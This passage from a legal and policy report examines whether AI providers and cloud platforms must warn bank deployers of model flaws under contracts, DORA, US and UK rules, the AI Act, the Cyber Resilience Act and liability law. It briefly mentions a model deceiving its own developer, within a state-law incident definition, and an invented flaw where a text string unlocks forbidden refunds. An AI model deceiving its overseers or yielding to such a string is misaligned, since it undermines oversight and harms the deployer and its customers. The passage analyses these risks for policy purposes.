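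### Which cloud practices would help

Cloud companies had to divide security duties with their customers long before they sold language models. Under what AWS calls the *shared responsibility model*, the cloud company secures the buildings, machines and software that runs the service. The customer secures what it puts there, including its data, settings and users' access. The split works because each side secures what it can control.

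A model's behaviour fits neither half. The provider created it and the deployer cannot repair it, yet the clauses on checking outputs leave the deployer to deal with the results. A cloud platform adds a third company. Anthropic states that it is not responsible for Bedrock or Vertex AI, and that changes to those platforms may materially affect a customer's use of its models. In September 2025, a routing fix reached all of Bedrock two weeks after its first release. Such a delay could fall outside both contracts, with Anthropic holding the platform responsible while the platform waits for Anthropic to act.

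Contracts can close that gap. In March 2024, customers who used Claude through Vertex AI contracted directly with Anthropic, under terms it wrote for the platform (Anthropic, 2024). An intermediary can also accept liability for its supplier. BRYTER is a software vendor that offers Claude inside its product, and its *Addendum Claude* keeps BRYTER liable to the customer if Anthropic fails in its data protection duties. BRYTER also promises to pass on certain legal changes without undue delay. These promises cover only data protection, but an intermediary could also agree to pass on a provider's warning about a flaw to customers whose names the provider does not have.

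Another common cloud practice is the *service level*, a promise that the service will be available for a stated share of each month. If it falls short, the customer receives a *service credit*, which is a discount on its bill. (OpenAI uses the same words for something else. In OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026), service credits are prepaid or promotional balances.)

Service levels measure availability, so a wrong letter from the bank's system counts as a successful reply if it arrives on time. Even if every flawed reply counted as a failure, the flaw alone would not breach a typical promise of 99.9%. The bank makes about 6 million calls in a 30-day month, so that promise allows 6,000 failures, and the flaw causes about 600.

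Service credits can even discourage a provider from taking a dangerous model offline. The provider may owe credits for the interruption, unless the agreement exempts emergencies, but owes nothing if it leaves the model running. A service level for safety would need to measure something other than uptime, such as the hours from discovery of a flaw to notice, or from notice to containment.

Independent audit reports cover more than availability, but they would not reveal the flaw either. The best known is SOC 2 Type II, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over several months. OpenAI supplies its latest reports once a year on written request, and Anthropic also supplies such reports. A report might show that only authorised staff could change a model, but it would not show whether the model misreads dates.

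Anthropic's audit clause normally lets a customer audit no more than once in 12 months, but the limit does not apply if there are signs that Anthropic is not complying. This exception is worth copying, and a contract could extend it to allow an extra audit when there is a known dangerous flaw.

Incident notices on a public status page come closest to what the bank needs. They began as outage reports, but they can also cover a model that is running badly. In September 2025, Anthropic used its status page to report that some models were giving worse answers. However, providers have no obligation to post such notices or send them to affected customers.

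Providers already write special terms for regulated customers. OpenAI requires a signed healthcare addendum before a customer may process protected health information, as defined by US law, and it has a separate addendum for government. A provider can therefore run one service under several sets of promises. Special terms do not always favour the customer. In its November 2026 terms for its financial plugins and ChatGPT for Financial Services, OpenAI warns that output may be inaccurate, delayed or outdated, and leaves users responsible for their decisions.

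### Who can get better terms

The contracts allow large customers to negotiate their own terms. If a signed order form conflicts with OpenAI's standard agreement, the order form takes precedence. A bank with enough business to offer could use that form to require OpenAI to warn it of dangerous flaws within 24 hours. Later changes to the standard terms generally do not affect an order form already signed by both sides.

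A small software company that orders through a web page has neither advantage. OpenAI can change its terms on 30 days' notice if it judges the change material, and continued use counts as acceptance. Any conditions the customer adds to a purchase order are void under the agreement.

Private contracts are seldom published, but the versions for US federal agencies show what a very large buyer can obtain. OpenAI agreed to refund unused fees if it discontinues a service, and not to materially reduce its services without the government's consent. It also dropped the government's duty to cover OpenAI against other people's claims. The federal version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* adds a warranty that its services "are intended to operate" in accordance with their model cards, the documents in which a developer describes a model's abilities and limits. Anthropic also warrants that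 the services' overall security will not materially decrease.

Neither version adds a duty to warn of a flaw. In its version, OpenAI still declines to promise that it will correct defects, and both versions keep a 12-month cap, with a few exceptions. An agency that wants a warning has to ask for one separately.

Bargaining power only partly explains these gains. According to OpenAI's government addendum, the company changed some of its ordinary terms because they are inconsistent with procurement law. Anthropic's warranty about model cards looks more like something a buyer asked for.

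Providers have a reasonable case for keeping the standard terms modest. Low prices depend on limited liability, and Anthropic calls its limits "an essential basis of the bargain". A flaw in a widely used model can harm thousands of deployers in the same week, and a provider that had promised to compensate them all in full might go bankrupt. Keeping engineers available at any hour also costs money, and it is reasonable to charge the customers who want this.

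The same case is much weaker for notice. Once a provider has written a warning for its largest customer, sending it to the rest takes very little extra work. If only negotiated contracts require notice, a large bank could switch off a dangerous model while a small lender using the same model goes on sending wrong letters. The small lender is also less likely to find the flaw itself, since it makes fewer calls to the model and has fewer people to examine them. Support and compensation can reasonably vary with what a customer pays, but the standard terms should require providers to warn every affected customer.

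Financial regulators require banks to include certain terms in their contracts with important technology suppliers. This gives banks leverage that most small deployers lack, because a bank can tell a provider that those terms are not negotiable.

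## What do financial regulators already require of technology suppliers?

The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom each have rules on what a bank's technology suppliers must tell it when something goes wrong. The EU makes the bank write most of these duties into its contracts, while the US and UK rules bind certain suppliers directly. All three sets of rules deal mainly with outages and cyber attacks, and none clearly requires a model's developer to warn a bank about a flaw in a model that is still running.

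### The EU: duties in the bank's contracts

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment companies and most other financial firms. It also covers the information and communication technology (ICT) services they buy, which it defines as digital and data services provided through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. A hosted model fits that definition, but model weights that a bank downloads once and runs itself probably do not, since nobody is providing an ongoing service.

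Article 30 of DORA lists clauses that a bank's contract with a technology supplier must contain. An ordinary supplier therefore owes these duties, including any duty to warn, to the bank under the contract rather than directly under DORA, and the bank answers to its regulator if a clause is missing. When the bank buys a model through a cloud platform, its contract is often with the platform, so the clauses bind the model's developer only if the platform has included them in its own contract with the developer.

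DORA requires every contract for ICT services to oblige the supplier to help the bank with any ICT incident related to the service, either at no extra cost or at a cost fixed in advance. The clause applies to incidents, so a provider could refuse free help with a flaw that has not yet harmed anyone. DORA also does not specify how much help the supplier must give or how soon. The standard commercial terms of OpenAI and Anthropic do not contain the required clause, so a European bank has to obtain it separately.

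The contract must contain more provisions if the service supports a "critical or important function". That term includes any function whose defective performance would materially impair the bank's compliance with financial services law. The bank's dispute system could well qualify if that law sets the deadlines that the model misreads.

For these functions, the contract must set precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets and give the bank the right to inspect and audit the supplier. It must also require the supplier to report any development that might materially affect its ability to provide the service effectively "in line with agreed service levels".

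Whether the provider must tell the bank about a flaw depends on the agreed service levels. If they measure only availability, a model that gets 1 deadline in 10,000 wrong still meets them, and the provider has nothing to report. If the bank has negotiated a limit of, say, 1 wrong deadline in 100,000 letters, the same flaw exceeds the limit tenfold. DORA requires qualitative targets, which gives the bank a good argument for requesting such a limit. But the Act does not specify what the targets must measure, and a provider that disclaims any guarantee of accuracy in its standard terms may well refuse.

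Article 28 requires the bank to be able to end the contract in circumstances that include a significant breach by the supplier, evidence of weaknesses in how it manages ICT risk, and circumstances found through monitoring that could alter the service's performance. The bank can use this right in response to a flaw only if it knows about the flaw. For critical or important functions, the bank also needs a tested exit plan that covers a decline in service quality, and the contract must provide an adequate transition period. That gives the bank far more time than the five business days in OpenAI's standard terms.

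Article 30 sets no deadline in hours for the supplier's notice, so the parties choose one. The bank's own deadlines are much stricter, according to the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) by the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, securities markets and insurance. The bank must notify its regulator within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that first notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. If the incident affects customers' financial interests, the bank must also tell them without undue delay.

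These periods start when the bank becomes aware of the incident, so a supplier's delay in reporting it does not put the bank in breach, but it does delay informing the regulator and the customers. If the bank itself finds another customer's card number in a letter, its 24 hours may also run out before Anthropic's 48-hour limit for reporting a data breach does.

DORA adds direct oversight of *critical third parties*, suppliers that financial authorities have designated because many firms depend on them. One of the ESAs becomes the lead overseer of each designated supplier. The lead overseer assesses, among other things, how promptly the supplier reports material incidents to financial firms, and it can recommend changes to how the supplier rolls out patches and updates.

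The overseer's power to penalise is narrower. It covers suppliers that obstruct requests for information, investigations or follow-up reports, and the overseer can charge them up to 1% of their average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A supplier that rejects a recommendation has to explain why, and the overseer can publish a notice if the explanation is inadequate. The overseer could therefore press a designated cloud platform to warn banks sooner, but could not use this penalty to force it to.

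The ESAs addressed AI directly on 31 July 2026 in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks*. The paper concerns frontier models, the most capable ones available, and mainly the danger that attackers will use them to find and exploit weaknesses faster than banks can repair them. It encourages banks to list the AI components in their systems, patch high-risk systems proactively, and keep tests and rollback procedures ready in case a patch causes trouble. It is addressed to financial firms and creates no new duties for suppliers, and its annex of suggested actions expressly adds no requirements.

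Two passages are more relevant to the bank's problem. The statement calls for a review of each firm's risk limits to reflect both its own use of frontier models and its indirect exposure to them. The ESAs have also questioned designated suppliers about the risks these models bring, and expect to cover the subject in their 2027 examinations. An examiner could then ask a cloud platform how it passes on a developer's warning about a flaw, although the statement describes the subject as preparedness for AI-enabled threats.

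### The US: a direct duty that depends on harm

Three federal regulators supervise US banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Their *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021) created two separate duties, with compliance required from May 2022.

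The first duty falls on the bank, which must tell its regulator about a serious incident as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that one has occurred. This duty covers incidents that have materially disrupted or degraded the bank's operations, or are reasonably likely to, for example by cutting off a material portion of its customers.

The second duty belongs to the supplier, which the rule calls a bank service provider. It must notify each affected bank "as soon as possible" once it determines that a computer-security incident has materially disrupted or degraded its service for four or more hours, or is reasonably likely to do so. The notice goes to a contact the bank has named or, if there is none, to the bank's chief executive and chief information officer.

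Some commenters wanted to give suppliers 36 or 72 hours to alert banks. The agencies refused because they did not think suppliers could or should wait that long. The agencies also dropped their original proposal of immediate notice, so that a supplier would have time to assess what had happened. They expect suppliers to make a best effort to share whatever general information they have at the time, and leave each bank to work out how badly it is affected.

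Other commenters argued that contracts already covered notice. The agencies replied that the issue was important enough for "an independent regulatory requirement", which applies even where a contract promises less. The US rule shows that regulators can impose a duty to warn on a whole class of suppliers, which helps customers who cannot negotiate for one. One commenter had pointed out that community banks may have little bargaining power with their suppliers.

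The rule is much less useful for model flaws because of how it defines an incident. An event counts as a computer-security incident only if it does actual harm to a computer system or its data, whether by exposing them, corrupting them or making them unavailable. The original proposal also covered potential harm, but the agencies removed it after many commenters objected that it would produce too many notices about problems suppliers could fix before anyone suffered. The agencies also said that a near miss counts only if it causes actual harm.

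A provider therefore has nothing to report under this rule if its testers have found a flaw but know of nobody it has harmed. However, the rule covers accidents as well as attacks, because the agencies declined to exclude accidental causes. Their examples of serious incidents include a failed system upgrade that locks out customers and staff.

The four-hour test excludes more cases. Suppose the hosting fault from section 1 puts one customer's card number in another customer's letter. That is actual harm to confidentiality, but the service keeps running normally, so this rule would not require the supplier to tell the bank. The bank would have to rely on its contract or on privacy laws.

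It is also unclear whether the rule covers model providers. It applies to services subject to the Bank Service Company Act, a much older law whose list includes clerical, bookkeeping and statistical work done for banks. Sorting disputes and drafting letters could plausibly count as clerical work. One commenter asked for a list of the kinds of supplier covered, but the agencies answered with a definition that refers back to the Act. They did say that supplying a service as hosted software does not exempt it.

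A developer that sells a hosted model directly to a bank is therefore probably covered. The case for coverage is weaker when the bank buys the model through AWS, because the rule requires a supplier to notify its own bank customers, and the bank is AWS's customer. AWS would have to tell the bank about a qualifying incident in its own service, but nothing in the rule expressly requires the developer to tell AWS. One commenter wanted the definition of a serious incident to include incidents at suppliers' subcontractors, but the final definition does not mention them.

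### The UK: staged reports from designated suppliers

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical third parties, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority share oversight of them. The Treasury announced its first four designations in 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The four are regional companies belonging to Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Their designations took effect on 13 July 2026, and the Treasury can add more.

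All four sell cloud services, and banks get several of the models they use through these companies. But OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the first list, so the rules did not directly bind either company when oversight began. Banks remain responsible for managing their suppliers, whether or not the Treasury has designated those suppliers.

The Bank of England's (2024) rules apply to a designated supplier's *systemic* services, meaning those whose failure or disruption could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. Under Chapter 8, the supplier must report an incident in such a service in three stages, both to the regulators and to every affected firm.

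The supplier must send the first report as soon as practicable after the incident. It must describe the disruption, give the time of detection, list the services and areas affected, and state the cause if known. It must also name a contact for affected firms and estimate how long recovery will take. The supplier must report again after any significant change, including the end of the incident. A final report, due within a reasonable time after that, covers root causes, planned repairs with a timetable, how likely the incident is to recur, and anything that affected firms could do better.

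This suits the cases in section 2 much better than a single deadline would, because first notices in those cases were often incomplete. The rules also put the duty on the company that runs the service. If they had applied to Claude's routing bug in 2025, and the bug had been serious enough, AWS would have had to tell affected UK banks when Bedrock itself recovered.

No stage has a limit in hours, so a supplier could take several days to submit its first report and argue that nothing sooner was practicable.

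Chapter 4 requires each designated supplier to set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each systemic service. The supplier must also keep an *incident management playbook*, a plan for responding to incidents that covers how it will communicate with affected firms and support them. It must test the playbook in an exercise with a representative sample of those firms within 12 months of designation, and at least every two years after that. The first four suppliers therefore have until July 2027 to run their first exercise. A bank that takes part could ask for a scenario in which a model gives wrong answers but every availability monitor shows the service running normally.

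Chapter 7 comes closest to requiring the notice that the bank needs. It requires the supplier to have processes that give firms "sufficient and timely information" to manage the risks of using its systemic services. The information must include the results of tests and exercises, an annual self-assessment with redactions where appropriate, and the maximum tolerable level of disruption. The list is expressly non-exhaustive, and the duty applies even if no incident has occurred. A known flaw is a risk of using the service, so a bank could argue that the supplier must disclose it before anyone is harmed.

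However, the Bank of England deals with potential problems more explicitly in Chapter 9. If something could seriously affect a supplier's ability to deliver a systemic service, the supplier must tell the regulators immediately. The chapter does not mention firms, so the supplier could reasonably conclude that it should warn the regulators first and wait to tell the banks until there is an incident. Regulators could remove the doubt by stating that Chapter 7 covers serious flaws that have not yet caused an incident.

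### When is a model "not performing as intended"?

Under the UK rules, a service can be disrupted while it is still running, because disruption includes a partial decline in quality and "the service not performing as intended as a whole or in part". On an ordinary reading, the quoted wording covers a model that misjudges deadlines after an update, even if it answers every request on time.

The rules do not specify whose intention counts. A provider could argue that the model is working as intended because all language models make occasional mistakes and its documentation warns of them. The bank would reply that nobody intended an update to make the model worse at reading dates. The bank has the better argument when the fault is new or unexpected, especially if the provider's testers have recorded it as a flaw. The bank would struggle to make that argument if the model had always misread dates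 at the same rate.

Even if the bank wins that argument, a report is required only if the disruption is *serious*, which the rules do not define, and the service is systemic. About 20 wrong letters a day at one bank would hardly qualify as serious. But if 100 banks of the same size used the model in the same way, they would send about 2,000 wrong letters a day and mishandle some 120,000 disputes in two months. Customers might lose more confidence in banks over that than over an afternoon's outage.

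The outcome of the systemic test is harder to predict. AWS's basic computing and storage services would presumably pass, since so many firms run on them. A service that supplies AI models might pass only once banks depend on it for work they cannot quickly do another way. The definition allows for the combined effect of several services from one supplier, which may help an AI model service pass.

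An event that affects the supplier's operations also counts as an incident if it seriously affects, or may seriously affect, the confidentiality, integrity, authenticity or availability of firms' assets, including data, that the supplier can access. The leaked card number fits this test better than the wrong deadline does. One leaked number is unlikely to be serious enough, but a fault that mixed up thousands of requests might be.

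If Bedrock counted as systemic, the rules could indirectly affect a model's developer. AWS would have to identify the companies in its supply chain that are essential to the service, and take reasonable steps to ensure that they know about its duties and help it meet them. If the developer were one of those companies, AWS could reasonably ask it to report serious flaws to AWS promptly. The developer would still have no direct duty to the bank under these rules.

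### An outage and a flaw under all three regimes

Suppose first that a fault at the cloud platform makes the bank's model unavailable for six hours. About 50,000 calls fail. The bank knows about the outage within minutes, and mainly needs to know the cause and when the service will return.

A European bank's contract should provide for notice and for help at a known price. The bank may also have to report to its regulator, depending on whether the incident is major. According to DORA Docs' *Incident classification*, an incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves a malicious intrusion that may cause data loss or meets at least two of several thresholds. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds. The European Supervisory Authorities found that most major incidents in 2025 qualified because of how long they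 lasted or how many customers and transactions they affected.

In the US, a six-hour outage exceeds the four-hour threshold, so the platform would have to notify the bank if the rule covers its service. In the UK, the platform would have to send all three reports if its service is systemic and the outage is serious. The rules are far from perfect, but they give the bank some help in every jurisdiction.

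Now suppose the model stays available but, after an update, misreads 1 deadline in 10,000. The provider's testers know about the flaw, but the bank does not.

Under DORA, the bank learns of the flaw only if its contract sets a target that the flaw breaches, or if the bank has negotiated a separate duty to report flaws. Under the US rule, the testers' discovery does not count as actual harm. Once wrong letters go out, a lawyer could argue that the flaw has damaged the integrity of the bank's information. But in any four hours the bank makes about 33,000 calls, of which about three are flawed, which is hard to call a material degradation of the service. The UK rules might cover the flaw if the platform's service is systemic and enough banks are affected.

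| | EU: DORA | US: notification rule | UK: critical third party rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty to warn the bank | The supplier, under clauses the bank must put in its contract | Suppliers of covered services, directly | Suppliers the Treasury has designated, directly |
| What triggers notice | A development that might materially affect agreed service levels | Actual harm, plus material disruption or degradation for four hours or more, or the likelihood of it | Serious disruption of a systemic service, or a serious effect on firms' assets |
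| When the clock starts | As the contract provides | When the supplier determines that such an incident has happened | When the incident occurs |
| Time allowed | As the contract provides | As soon as possible | As soon as practicable |
| Who receives the notice | The bank | Each affected bank | Regulators and affected firms |
| Six-hour outage | Notice, if it affects agreed service levels | Notice, if the service is covered | Notice, if the outage is serious and the service systemic |
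| Flaw in a service that stays up | Notice only if the contract has a suitable target or clause | Almost certainly no notice | Possible notice, if many firms are affected |

The European bank may have its own reporting duty once it discovers the wrong letters. DORA defines an ICT-related incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of network and information systems and harms data or services. A model that misreads dates without any intruder meets the harm requirement more easily than the security one.

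But DORA has a separate category for payment-related incidents, which need not involve a security breach. It covers any unplanned event that adversely affects a bank's payment-related services, and a system for disputed card payments arguably provides such a service. The incident is major if the adverse effect on those services is high.

A flaw could meet some of the thresholds without any downtime. The regulation counts customers who "were adversely impacted" as well as those who could not use a service, according to Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*. An incident can also meet a threshold by damaging the bank's reputation, which includes drawing repeated complaints from different customers or making the bank likely to fail regulatory requirements. Wrongly rejected disputes could easily lead to both the complaints and the regulatory failure.

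So the bank might have 24 hours to report a flaw that its provider had known about for two months and had no duty to disclose. The regulator would learn about the flaw from the bank rather than from the provider.

### What the first year of EU incident data leaves out

In the first annual figures under DORA, EU financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm. They attributed 29% of these, or about 980, to a failure at a third party.

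The figures do not represent 980 separate failures, because each affected firm files its own report and a single fault at a shared supplier can produce dozens. When faulty storage hardware caused the central banks' TARGET payment services to fail in February 2025, the number of reports rose visibly. "Third party" also includes other financial firms and infrastructure providers as well as technology suppliers. The ESAs left out about 15% of the incidents notified during the year because no final report had arrived by their cut-off date, and they warn that firms and countries still report differently.

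The figures don't show how many of the 3,383 incidents involved AI. The number could be zero or several hundred. Firms choose from five broad root causes: malicious actions, process failure, system failure or malfunction, human error and external events. A bank whose model had sent wrong letters might choose system failure, or an external event if it blamed the supplier. The published total would not distinguish that incident from one caused by a broken disk.

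About 58% of the major incidents affected fewer than 1,000 transactions, if any. The bank's flaw would take 50 days to spoil 1,000 disputes, so its size alone would not make it unusual among reported incidents. The US agencies seem to have had much rarer events in mind. In 2021 they expected about 150 reportable incidents a year among roughly 5,000 deposit-taking institutions and other firms they supervise, although that was a forecast and the EU figure is a count.

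The report also has no figures for how long suppliers took to warn affected firms. Supervisors could collect them fairly easily by asking each firm when its supplier detected the problem and when the supplier told the firm. The answers would show whether the notice clauses that DORA requires are working.

The ESAs suggest that most incidents did limited harm to customers partly because firms detected and contained them quickly. That may be true of outages, which are hard to miss. But firms can report only the incidents they notice, so a bank that never learned its letters were wrong would not have reported them.

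## What do AI, product-security and liability laws add?

Most laws written for AI require a provider to report serious problems to a government, not to its customers. The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act each include a duty to warn customers, but the AI Act's duty does not start until December 2027, and the Cyber Resilience Act's may not cover a hosted model. Liability law sets no deadline for a warning. A provider that fails to warn can have to pay damages, but mostly for kinds of harm that the bank's flaw does not cause.

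### Reports that go to a government

The EU's AI Act regulates models separately from the systems companies build with them. It calls a model *general-purpose* if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It adds duties for the most capable of these models, whose failures could spread across the EU market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a provider of one of these most capable models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The report goes to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the EU, and where appropriate to national authorities.

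A Code of Practice, which providers may sign to help show that they comply, replaces that phrase with specific deadlines, which run from when the provider learns of its model's involvement. The provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. It must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks.

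These reports cover the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and any related pattern of near misses. The bank would want all of this, but the Code only requires providers to give it to the authorities. The Code also requires providers to make it easier for deployers and users to report incidents to them (artificialintelligenceact.eu), but it does not require providers to give the bank any information in return.

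The US state laws are similar in design but have a higher threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

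The term covers four kinds of event:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or injury
- loss of control over a model, with the same result
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident
- a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

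Twenty wrong letters a day would not come close.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, so a bank's regulator could hear about an incident before the bank does.

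Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might check whether a developer had warned its customers, but only if the developer had promised to do so.

None of the three laws appears to give a deployer a right to notice, and they do little to force containment. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, concludes that state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but do not give anyone the power to halt a running system. Perez surveyed forty AI laws and other instruments across the US, Europe and Asia, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping.

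### Duties to tell the deployer

*Article 20* of the EU's AI Act imposes a duty very close to the one the bank needs. It applies to *high-risk* systems, such as those used to decide who gets a job or a loan. A provider that has reason to consider that such a system does not meet the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. The duty can apply before anyone is harmed, so a finding by the provider's own testers could be enough. Because the requirements include an appropriate level of accuracy, the duty could cover a model that misreads dates even when nobody is attacking it.

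This duty is not yet in force. Because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly or a public authority uses it. A deployer that buys an older, unchanged system in 2029 might therefore have no right to this notice.

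The bank's dispute system probably isn't high-risk anyway. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess whether people are creditworthy, but not systems that sort disputed card payments. Giving the model a refund tool would not necessarily change that. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones.

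The gap is even larger when the supplier provides only a model. In the AI Act, "provider" also means a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. Suppose the bank used the hosted model to build a system for scoring loan applicants. The bank would then be the provider of a high-risk system, and Article 20 would require it to correct any fault immediately, even a flaw in the model that it could not see or change. The company that developed the model would have no duty under that article.

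The 2026 amendments partly fill this gap. Article 25 now expressly requires the supplier of an AI model and the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the system's provider needs to comply. Regulators can fine a company that breaches this duty. The bank could argue that the information it needs includes flaws, since it cannot correct a fault nobody has told it about. But the article does not mention notice of new flaws or set a deadline, and it too starts in December 2027 at the earliest.

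Another part of Article 25 does mention "known limitations and failure modes". It applies when one company turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by changing its purpose. The original provider must then tell the new one about those limitations and give it technical access for testing. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the original provider can avoid this duty by expressly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, which it could presumably do in one sentence of its standard terms.

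Providers of general-purpose AI models already have one duty to deployers. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, they must give documentation to companies that intend to build AI systems on their models, and keep it up to date. The documentation must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce such duties a year later, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duty applies whether or not a system is high-risk, so it covers the bank's dispute system.

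A tendency to misread deadlines is a limitation, and a provider that knew about it for months without updating its documentation could hardly call it current. But Article 53 sets no deadline for an update and does not require the provider to alert anyone. The provider could add a line to a long technical document that the bank's staff last opened a year ago. It can also withhold trade secrets. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is in the most capable group, so a deployer that runs published weights may get no documentation.

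The Code of Practice helps only slightly. Its signatories commit to giving relevant information to companies that build on their models, according to ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. They also agree to answer requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. That would help if the bank already suspected a problem. Experts argued in MLex's *EU’s code for AI models insufficient for downstream compliance, experts warn* that these measures do not give deployers enough to meet their own duties for high-risk uses.

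### Does the Cyber Resilience Act cover a hosted model?

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices, has a much more practical notice rule. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. These reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification.

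The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, and tell them what they can do to protect themselves. The Act does not set a deadline in hours for this, but if the manufacturer fails to inform users in time, the response team may do so instead.

Whether the bank benefits depends on what counts as a product. The Act covers software and hardware that a company places on the EU market, along with any "remote data processing" the product needs to perform one of its functions. The manufacturer must have designed the software for that processing or been responsible for its design. Weights sold for download seem to count as software, and a model that a company runs remotely for its own phone app seems to count as the app's remote data processing.

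The bank has bought neither of these. Its own program calls a hosted model, and a service sold on its own is generally outside the Act. A lawyer could argue that many providers also distribute a small software package for calling the model, and that the hosted model is the remote part of that package. If that argument fails, a provider could have to warn people who use its app about a flaw in the model but not have to warn the bank about the same flaw.

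Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, a high-risk AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's security requirements also meets those of the AI Act. The amendments confirm that some AI systems are products under both laws, but they don't settle whether every hosted model is.

The table applies these laws to the four invented flaws from section 1. It leaves out Article 20 because the dispute system is probably not high-risk.

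| Flaw | AI Act documentation duty, now | State incident laws | Cyber Resilience Act, if it covers the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of text unlocks forbidden refunds | Arguably an update to the documentation, with no deadline | No notice to the bank | Notice to users once attackers exploit it |
| A letter contains another customer's card number | Probably nothing, since the fault is in the hosting software | No notice to the bank | Probably notice to users, if the security incident is severe |
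| The model sends the same refund twice | Arguably an update to the documentation, with no deadline | No notice to the bank | Nothing, unless an attacker can cause it |
| The model misreads deadlines | Arguably an update to the documentation, with no deadline | No notice to the bank | Nothing |

Even if the Act covers the model, its notice rule would not help while only the provider's testers know the refund string. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also deal with vulnerabilities without delay and publish information about them once an update is available. Waiting for the update makes sense for software, where an earlier warning could help attackers more than customers. It works badly for a model flaw that may take months to correct, because the bank could contain the problem in the meantime if it knew.

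### Whom do the liability laws compensate?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. It counts software as a product, including AI systems and software supplied over the internet. Manufacturers are also liable for defects introduced by their later updates, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety while the product is still under their control. These update rules fit hosted models well, because providers can usually change such models at any time.

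Only individuals can claim, however, and only for certain kinds of harm. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for professional purposes, and loss of data, unless the data is used even partly for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss. The bank in section 3 could not use the directive to recover any of the $360,000 it spent correcting disputes, nor could a cardholder use it to recover $200 lost because a letter gave the wrong deadline.

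A deployer that compensates a victim may still be able to recover part of the money from the provider. If the bank and the provider are both liable for the same injury, the victim can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can seek a share from the other under national law. A contract cannot reduce the victim's compensation, but it may well limit what one company can recover from the other, so the liability caps in providers' standard terms could leave the bank paying most of the compensation.

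The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill published in July 2026, would treat deployers better on this point if a state enacted it. It would treat the developer of a highly capable model as the manufacturer of a product, even after ordinary fine-tuning or prompt-writing by a deployer. Developers, distributors and deployers that helped cause the harm would each be liable for all of it, and any of them could then claim contributions from the others.

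When dividing the cost, courts would consider who caused the harm, who contributed to the defect and who had access to information about the model's risks. If a court ordered the bank to pay a customer $1 million, and assigned three-quarters of the responsibility to a provider that had known about the flaw for two months, the bank could claim $750,000 from the provider. The bill also voids any contract clause that limits claims under the bill or requires another company to cover the developer's liability for them. OpenAI's standard requirement that customers cover it against claims about their applications would therefore not apply in such a case.

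It is less certain that the bank could recover its own losses. The bill does not define harm and relies on each state's existing product liability law. In most states, a business cannot use that law to recover purely financial loss from a defective product and has to rely on its contract. The bank would probably have to bear the $360,000 itself under the bill too. A legislature that wanted to protect deployers would need to state explicitly that they can recover their costs.

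### Would liability bring earlier notice or fewer tests?

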